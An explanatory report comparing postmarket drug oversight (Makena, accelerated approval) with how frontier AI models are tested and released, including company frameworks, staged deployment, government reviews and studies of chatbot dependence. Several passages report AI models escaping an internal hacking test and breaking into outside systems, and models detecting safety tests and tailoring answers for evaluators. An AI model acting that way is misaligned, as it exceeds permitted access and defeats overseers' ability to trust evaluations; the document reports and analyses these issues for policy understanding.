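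In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy but restricted its distribution. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, and only registered pharmacies could dispense it. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Every patient joined a registry, which recorded who took the drug and what happened to them. A registry shows how many users there were for each reported case, which investigators of the pill didn't know. But thalidomide was an easy case in one respect, because everyone knew which harm to prevent and how to prevent it.

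The FDA does not often use its 2007 power to order safety studies for vaccines, which, like the pill, go mostly to healthy people. *Characteristics of Postmarketing Studies for Vaccines* counted 128 follow-up studies for 35 vaccines approved between 2006 and 2020. Only three were ordered under that power, while 45 came from a law on testing products in children, eight came from accelerated approvals, and 72 were voluntary commitments. The small number of orders may not be a cause for alarm, because the FDA can order a study only when its routine surveillance would not be enough.

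Voluntary commitments are a poor substitute. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that only 15 per cent of those attached to drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 were for clinical studies, and most of the rest concerned manufacturing quality. Companies nearly always registered the trials and reported results, but usually after the deadline.

It is unclear whether the 2007 power would have revealed that the pill caused blood clots if the FDA had had it in 1960. Officials then suspected that the pill might cause cancer, so they would presumably have ordered a study of that. The study could have detected the clots within a few years if it had recorded every serious illness among users and a group of non-users, but it would have missed them if it had recorded only tumours.

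### Accelerated approval, step by step

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 under pressure from patients, especially people with AIDS, who did not want to wait for long trials. It is available only for serious conditions that existing treatments do not treat well. A company first shows that its drug improves an early measure, usually a surrogate endpoint such as tumour shrinkage on a scan, which matters to the patient only if it leads to a longer or better life. The measure can also be an intermediate clinical endpoint, an outcome that patients experience but that falls short of the final benefit.

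If the FDA judges that the early measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, it can approve the drug. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test for that benefit. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) found that the FDA typically allowed three and a half years for this. A successful trial turns the accelerated approval into a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the drug.

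In principle, this makes it easier for the FDA to remove a drug than it was with the high-dose pills in 1988, because a failed confirmatory trial is sufficient grounds. The company is still entitled to a hearing. Until the end of 2022, it had 15 days to ask for one and another 30 to submit its evidence, and a committee of outside advisers attended the hearing before the agency decided.

The FDA still regularly grants accelerated approval. In early December 2026 it approved neladalkib this way for adults with a form of lung cancer who have already had other treatment, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants an accelerated approval to neladalkib for ALK+ NSCLC* (2026).

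The pill could not have qualified for accelerated approval, because it did not treat a serious disease and nobody doubted that it prevented pregnancy. The open question in 1960 was how it would affect women's health over many years. Accelerated approval mostly postpones the question of whether a drug helps, which a trial of several hundred or a few thousand patients can often answer. Finding out in advance that the pill could cause blood clots would have taken a far larger trial.

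### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. It contained a synthetic progestogen, the same class of hormone as one of the pill's two ingredients. In a trial of 463 women, 37.1 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 per cent of those on placebo. The trial did not show that the babies were healthier, and the researchers had not designed it to. But premature babies are more likely to fall ill or die, so fewer early births ought to mean healthier babies. The FDA accepted early birth as an intermediate endpoint, approved Makena in February 2011, and required a second trial that would also look at the babies' health.

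That trial enrolled 1,708 women. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) reports that 11.0 per cent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent on placebo, a difference well within the range of chance. Babies in the Makena group did no better than those in the placebo group.

Makena's approval made it harder to find out whether it worked. According to *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*, the second trial had trouble recruiting in the United States because the drug was already on sale there and doctors regarded it as standard care. Only 22 per cent of the participants were American, and 61 per cent came from Russia and Ukraine. At the FDA's hearing, the patient representative on the advisory committee said that if the drug were on the market and she were asked to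 join a trial, she "would find a way to get it."

Covis, the maker of Makena, defended the drug by arguing that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk, so the trial could not cancel out the first. This was a serious argument, because the women in the two trials did differ in race, education and obstetric history. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, reports that staff at the FDA's drug centre looked for any risk factor that changed how well the drug worked and found none in the first trial. They also saw no effect of the drug in the higher-risk groups they examined in the second.

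Covis then proposed keeping Makena approved for a narrower group. Among 87 high-risk women in the second trial, the drug appeared to help on a new measure, the time from joining the trial to giving birth. That measure would have counted a stillbirth the same as a live birth. Covis had also chosen the group and the measure after the results were in, and a company that looks at enough combinations will usually find one that favours its drug.

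Covis also complained that the second trial was too small, because few of the women had early births. One committee member, Dr Ellenberg, replied that even a small trial of a drug that works should lean towards a benefit, and this one did not. The trial's confidence interval supports her point. It ran from a 29 per cent reduction in early births to a 26 per cent increase, so it does not include the reduction of about 32 per cent found in the first trial (37.1 divided by 54.9 is 0.68). The comparison is rough, because the first trial's main measure was birth before 37 weeks and the second's was birth before 35.

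The committee voted 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit. It voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena was effective, and 14–1 against leaving it on sale during another trial. Several members stressed that nobody had proved the drug useless, but they thought FDA approval should require more than the absence of such proof.

The whole process took twelve years. Most of the dates below come from FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023).

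| Date | Event | Years since approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | Accelerated approval | 0 |
| October 2018 | Main data collection for the second trial ends | 7.7 |
| October 2019 | Results published | 8.7 |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 9.7 |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants Covis a hearing | 10.5 |
| 17–19 October 2022 | Hearing | 11.7 |
| 6 April 2023 | Withdrawal | 12.2 |

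More than a third of that time passed after the trial had collected its main data. Sales peaked at $387 million in 2017, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*. Those sales gave the maker a reason not to hurry, though the trouble with recruitment might explain the slow trial by itself. Between 2019 and 2021, at least 66,260 women on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, received Makena or a generic copy, at a cost of $362 million.

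Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market. Fortune (2023) reported that in every earlier case the company had withdrawn its drug once the agency made its intentions clear. So a company willing to contest removal could keep a drug on sale for two and a half years after the FDA proposed removing it.

The required second trial also could not have detected cancers that appeared in the children decades later, because its safety objective was to rule out an increase in deaths before or soon after birth. A 2022 study discussed at the hearing had found more cancer among the children of women who took the same hormone during pregnancy, though FDA officials acknowledged the study's limitations and called the risk only potential.

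### How many of the studies get done?

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department investigated late confirmatory trials, after the FDA's accelerated approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm the year before had drawn attention to the whole programme. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers all 278 accelerated approvals by the FDA's drug centre from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and for 35 of those at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were between five and almost twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

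Deshmukh and colleagues found that of 100 confirmatory trials that companies had completed or were due to complete by September 2021, 54 were late. This figure is worse than the inspector general's but does not conflict with it, because the inspector general's 104 unfinished cases include many whose deadlines had not arrived and leave out trials that companies had finished late. The 54 per cent is the better guide to whether promised studies arrive on time. Companies did complete half of the late trials, typically about a year after the deadline. Another 24 were still outstanding, typically 1.8 years overdue, and in the remaining three cases the company had withdrawn the drug for that use.

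The programme looks better if a year's delay is acceptable. By the end of 2021 the FDA had converted half of all accelerated approvals into regular ones, in a median of 3.2 years, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. The FDA or the drugs' makers had withdrawn another 12 per cent. Withdrawal took far longer, with a median of 10.4 years for drugs approved between 1992 and 2001 and 9.7 years for those approved in the following decade.

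A company has more reason to prove that a good drug works than to test a doubtful one, which may lose its sales when the results come in. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* supports this explanation. Among 102 cancer approvals that became regular ones, the drugs with the greatest benefit gained regular approval fastest, and the paper advises patients and doctors to treat a late trial as a warning sign. The difference in speed may also have a more innocent cause, since a large benefit takes less time to demonstrate than a small one.

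A finished trial does not always show whether a drug helps patients live longer. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of the 38 drugs it examined, every confirmatory trial again relied on surrogate endpoints, such as how long a tumour went without growing. The FDA can also release a company from a required study if it decides the study is no longer feasible or would not produce useful data.

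### Europe's yearly renewal

The European Union has had a similar system since 2006. A conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year, and to renew it the company must report its progress on the studies it owes. An American accelerated approval has no expiry date, so the drug stays on sale until the FDA or the company withdraws it. In theory, the European rule should make companies more likely to finish their studies on time.

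*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* followed a small set of cancer approvals by the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) until December 2018. Half of the European approvals that carried clinical follow-up duties had met all of them, but only one had done so on time, and every unfinished one was behind schedule. Of 17 American approvals, 13 had met all their duties, five of them on time. The American record looks better partly because the FDA had released companies from five duties and counted those as fulfilled on time.

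These numbers are too small to show which system is better, and they include follow-up studies attached to regular approvals as well as conditional ones. In both Europe and the United States, delays were shorter for studies attached to conditional or accelerated approvals. The median delay for these studies was six months in Europe and zero in the United States, compared with 29 and 17.5 months for studies attached to regular approvals. Companies may work faster when their permission to sell depends on the study, but these studies may also have been easier to do.

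### Trials that start before approval

In December 2022, Congress passed a law meant to deal with late confirmatory trials. More than a year after approval, some companies had not finalised a protocol or enrolled any patients, according to *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. The law allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be "underway prior to approval" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence*, 2025) or start within a set time afterwards. The agency can also set enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date. Companies must report their progress every six months instead of once a year.

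This requirement addresses Makena's recruitment problem. Patients have more reason to join a trial when they cannot get the drug outside it, so a company that enrols most of its participants before approval is less likely to lose them because they can get the drug by prescription instead. The requirement does little to speed up the withdrawal of drugs that fail, although the same law also revised the withdrawal procedure.

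In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on when a trial counts as under way. It is too early to know how much the change in the law has helped. Most published figures on delay concern drugs approved before the change, and many of the trials it covers are not yet due because the typical deadline is three and a half years. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* found problems with three of the 24 approvals it reviewed. The FDA had granted all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both. Two of the drugs have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is delayed.

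Regular approvals do not carry the automatic duty to run a confirmatory trial, even when they rely on surrogate endpoints. A 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA, described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, found that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, and that these also relied on surrogate endpoints. The FDA is still changing its rules, and in October 2026 it introduced a new framework for rare disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

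### What patients gained from early access

Some trials ran late and some drugs failed, but defenders of accelerated approval point out that other drugs worked and reached patients years earlier. Imatinib, for example, greatly improved the outlook for people with one form of leukaemia.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, took cancer drugs for uses that had accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, before the FDA had either confirmed or withdrawn them. These patients gained about 76,164 years of life in total, an average of five months each. Only 45 per cent of the patients took a drug for a use in which it prolonged life, and three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the years gained. Another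 17 per cent of patients took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

The researchers estimated these figures with a model, assuming that without early access the patients would have had the comparison treatment used in the trials. When a prescription could have been for several uses, they assigned it to one that prolonged life, which probably raises the total. They stopped counting at the end of 2022, when some patients still had years to live, which lowers it. Their measure doesn't count the benefit of drugs that made patients feel better without extending their lives.

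Even so, a gain of tens of thousands of years of life is a strong argument against making every patient wait for a confirmatory trial. The FDA could not have approved only the three best drugs early, because nobody knew at the time which those would be. The argument is strongest for people who may die before the trial ends. A healthy woman in 1960 could have used a diaphragm, with a higher risk of pregnancy, while she waited for the pill, and a person waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the old one.

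## What must a frontier AI model pass before release today, and over what period is it tested?

Companies decide for themselves whether to release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union, largely by rules that they wrote and can change. They do not need premarket approval of the kind Searle had to win for the pill. Some laws require companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and in June 2026 the US government invited companies to show it their strongest models before release.

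### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, have each published a policy for the most dangerous things a model might do. The policies grew out of the idea that a company should work out how a model could contribute to a disaster, identify the ability it would need, and test for that ability. If the model has it, the company must add safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

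The usual examples are helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems and automating AI research. Some thresholds are very high. Anthropic (2026) sets its threshold for AI research at compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Testers can check for many of these abilities without involving users, for example by giving the model a hacking task and seeing whether it succeeds. Such tests work for dangers that would exist from the first day of release, but they can't reveal harm that builds up in people who use the model for months.

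Even for sudden dangers, test results are becoming harder to interpret. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to establish and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy, which now relies on Risk Reports in which Anthropic estimates the risk from all the models it has deployed.

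According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic bases its decision to go ahead partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. The company can therefore state that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still release its model. The February policy required an independent review only if a model was highly capable and Anthropic had heavily redacted the report. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review.

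Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version that year. Some of the changes, such as the Trust's new power, strengthened oversight. But a company that can revise its policy every few weeks can also loosen it, so its commitments about future models could change before those models are released.

Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, adds that an internal body must approve a written safety case before a model's wide release. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest update in April 2026 but called its governance section thin and objected that the company still relies on its own judgement.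 In 1960 the FDA also depended on data from the company, Searle, but the agency decided whether the data were good enough.

### From research to staff to the public

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company considered the original version, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

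In between, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal hacking test in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early evidence had also emerged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's top level of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. According to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a model starts in research, cut off from the internet, then goes to OpenAI's own staff, and finally to the public. Before each move, the company reviews the model and its safeguards, and it may stop training or cancel the release if the evidence falls short.

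Before staff get a model, OpenAI checks whether it tries to evade security restrictions and how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. Testers also replay past work sessions from Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see what the new model would do. Employees then use the new model for their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. The company monitors all of this use and considers what it learns when deciding on a public release.

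The final review adds more safety tests and automated attacks on the model's defences. Outsiders also test the most capable models. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model. After release, the company looks for accounts involved in hacking, biological weapons or copying the model, and for cases where the model itself misbehaves.

OpenAI's internal stage is the closest thing in this process to a clinical trial, because people use the model for real tasks and someone records what happens. But the monitors mainly check for dangerous actions by the model, such as sending confidential data to the wrong place. Finding out whether an employee was losing the ability to write code unaided would require different monitoring.

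The number of employees also limits what the company can learn. Suppose 5,000 of them use a model for a month and none has a particular severe reaction to it. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one user in 1,667 a month, or 60,000 cases a month among 100 million users. The employees are also all adults with jobs, so testing on them can't show how the model affects a lonely 14-year-old.

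Since November, four outside organisations that study AI models (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) have also been assessing OpenAI's work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists what they assess: the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), the safeguards and the monitoring. This makes OpenAI less likely to overlook a dangerous model, though the assessments still mostly examine the model's behaviour, not its effect on users.

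OpenAI also wants to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries produce. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". These guidelines apply to training, so they protect more against a model that escapes before release than against one that harms its customers.

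### Emotional reliance, skills and jobs

The companies' frameworks cover catastrophes, but a company can test for other harms outside its framework. Google DeepMind, for example, leaves less severe risks to Google's general responsibility and safety practices. OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it announced that its standard safety tests for future models would include emotional reliance, a slow psychological harm in which users become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot.

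That was a real change, but the test rates the model's replies in difficult conversations and doesn't follow users to see whether they become dependent. Like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, a higher score matters only if it predicts a real benefit, here less dependence among users months later. To check that, researchers would have to follow users of models with different scores.

Google DeepMind has also had a threshold for harmful manipulation since 2025, which concerns models that can change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. It does not cover a student who stops learning to write because a chatbot does it well, even if the loss lasts for years, because the student has not been manipulated.

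A company probably couldn't set a pass mark for a model's effects on education or jobs before release. Whether a model puts translators out of work depends on how many employers buy it, what it costs and how good the competing models are. A tester with early access can't observe any of this. Even after release, people will use several companies' models and several versions of each, so researchers would struggle to trace a lost job to one of them. Medical researchers had a similar problem with blood clots in the 1960s, when new brands of the pill kept appearing.

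The time limits in these documents make sure that a company tests often enough to notice a new ability, but unlike the observation period in a drug trial, they don't require anyone to watch users for any length of time before the next release. Anthropic's original policy allowed at most three months between rounds of testing. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

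### Releasing to a few people first

Companies sometimes release a model in stages, to a small group first and then to more people. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

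OpenAI used the nine months to study the risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other researchers had begun to reproduce the model, so withholding it was achieving less. These were sensible reasons to release it. But the lack of visible misuse was weak evidence about the full model, because that model was not yet public and because people who use a model for propaganda don't usually disclose it.

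British testers of the pill had started small too, and they knew what they had to find out at each step, such as whether women could tolerate the dose. In 2019, OpenAI wanted to find out whether people would misuse GPT-2. It was not trying to learn how the model affected its users, and few members of the public used it.

In 2026 companies often limit access to their models because they worry about hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI's Daybreak and Rosalind programs offer advanced abilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences only to people it has vetted. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place on an index of model performance on 28 October.

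A company can learn a lot about technical faults from early users like these. It will learn much less about dependence or lost skills, because experts chosen for their work differ from the public, much as volunteers for contraceptive trials differ from other women. Limiting access also produces no evidence unless the company follows up the early users. Nobody followed up the women who took Enovid for menstrual disorders before 1960.

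### The American review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Those partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of important systems.

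The 30 days are a maximum, and an earlier draft allowed 90, according to Tom's Hardware. By comparison, the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to review an application. Thirty days may be enough for the NSA to find out whether a model can break into a bank's computers, but it would be much too short to observe a harm like depression, even if the review involved ordinary users. In the Danish data on hormonal contraception, antidepressant prescriptions did not clearly rise until the third month.

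Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence or permit. Adam Conner nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That may be fair if companies feel unable to refuse the NSA, but it is hard to judge from outside. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks which models the scheme covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

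Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials finalised the framework's details on 3 August without publishing them. The details were still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director spoke about the framework in August but did not say which companies were participating. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

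Keeping a hacking test secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on it. That reasoning doesn't obviously apply to the list of participants or the rules for choosing partners. The FDA's secrecy about the pill left the figure of 132 women unexplained for years.

At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

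### The laws in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The law doesn't require the state to approve the model. A more efficient training method could also produce an equally capable model that falls below the computing threshold.

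After release, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, the same deadline American drug companies have for reporting a serious and unexpected reaction. But only a narrow range of incidents counts. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The pill's clots would not have met this definition because each death was a separate event. At three extra deaths a year per 100,000 users, they would have killed about 150 of the five million American women on the pill in 1965.

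Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce what the law calls systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which California's law does not provide for.

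A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers who sign it give the Commission a report on each model when they put it on the market, and they monitor the model afterwards. They must all assess four risks: attacks on computer systems, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both the Californian and the European rules, covers the same four.

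The European definition of systemic risk covers much more than those four. It includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm can spread at scale. A regulator could argue that widespread emotional dependence on chatbots qualifies. That would give the Commission grounds to ask a developer for evidence, but the developer can still release the model before anyone has followed its users over time.

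| Rules | Before or at release | After release | Long-term social effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No duty in the order | Outside its scope, which is hacking ability |
| California, SB 53 | Published risk framework and a report on each new model | Reports of critical safety incidents | Covered only if they amount to a catastrophe in a single incident |
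| European Union, AI Act and code | Notification, testing and reduction of systemic risks | Continued monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Possible under the broad definition, but not among the code's four named risks |

### Four models in seven weeks

On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that pace Google would release about 15 models in six months, the time it took for the Danish women's risk of starting an antidepressant to peak. By the time researchers had six months of data on one model, many of its users would have moved on to another.

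Google may have tested each model for two weeks or more, since a company can test several models at once. Closely related models can also share some of the evidence, and the seven weeks may have been unusually busy. Even after a model is replaced, researchers can learn something about its successors from its results, much as blood clots in users of early brands of the pill were a reason for caution about later ones.

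Testing appears to have become shorter. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The Decoder later noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since then. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". This is a reasonable defence for tests of ability, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but automation does not shorten the time it takes for a person to become dependent or forget a skill.

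### Models that recognise a test

A long series of tests is of limited use if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are being tested. For instance, a model may detect that a simulated company has inconsistent files and then give the answer its evaluators want.

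Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. The institute found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment. It also found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

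The 96 per cent figure measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. Its behaviour might have been the same without that suspicion, but the testers can't easily tell, because they would need to compare it with how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

Tests of how a model treats people are easier to pass by pretending than tests of what it can do. A model that recognises a conversation written to measure emotional reliance can encourage the imaginary user to see friends, then behave differently with someone who talks to it every night. A model might also hide its ability to design a working cyberattack, but it can't fake that ability if it lacks it.

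Monitoring real use partly avoids this problem, which is one reason OpenAI monitors its models while staff use them. The company can also compare a model's test results with its behaviour after release. That comparison would show whether the model behaves as well with the public as it did in testing, but the company would still have to follow the users themselves to learn how months of conversations had affected them.

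## What is known about the longer-horizon harms of AI, and how long did it take to find out?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people were using it before anyone published a large trial of how a month of conversations affects people. Researchers have since studied possible harms to mental health, skills, learning and jobs. They have made the most progress on effects that can be detected after a few weeks or months of exposure.

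### Four weeks of conversation

In March 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a trial of 981 adults, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

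Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. People who talked about personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

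Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This is the most worrying result, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for someone whose relationship ends in the second week and who then becomes lonelier and talks to the chatbot more. The dispute over the pill and mood has lasted for decades partly because of events like this.

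Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent using ChatGPT. But the voices had made people use it for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 4.4 with text), and adjusting for something the treatment changed can bring back the bias that random assignment removed. The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to it for hours.

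*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger trial by the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They had altered the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder by set amounts, much as a drug trial varies the dose. The warmest version joked, confided in the user and claimed to have experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant.

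In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more eager to seek AI companionship in the future.

About 45 per cent of participants came to like and want the AI more, which may be healthy. Another 23 per cent wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The pattern was identified from questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI.

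Warm versions made no measurable difference to emotional health over four weeks compared with cold ones. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. A shift of 0.05 would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. People who talked about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

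That last result does not necessarily mean that talking about feelings did harm. Kirk and colleagues also ran a study in which 1,506 people had a single conversation with the AI. Compared with that group, people who talked about politics for a month had improved, while people who talked about their feelings had not changed. This is weaker evidence than the rest because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. It is also the closest the research came to comparing AI with no AI.

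Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues used another AI model to rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth, and found that models became warmer each year. The typical 2025 model was slightly less warm than the version people became most attached to.

### A year with an AI companion

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people.

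By the second survey, 108 participants had given up chatbots, and the researchers kept them in the analysis with their use set to zero. Many studies of the pill handled this less well, counting women who had quit as ordinary non-users. But only 439 people, or 37 per cent, answered the second survey. The researchers applied a standard correction, which works only if its assumptions about the missing 63 per cent are right. It is also possible that people who were already becoming unhappy saw their friends less and turned to the chatbot.

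A smaller study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), had 110 users of AI companions talk to a new chatbot once a week for four weeks. This study was also correlational. The effects users perceived were associated mainly with how much they engaged with the chatbot and how much they saw it as having a mind of its own.

### A million people a week

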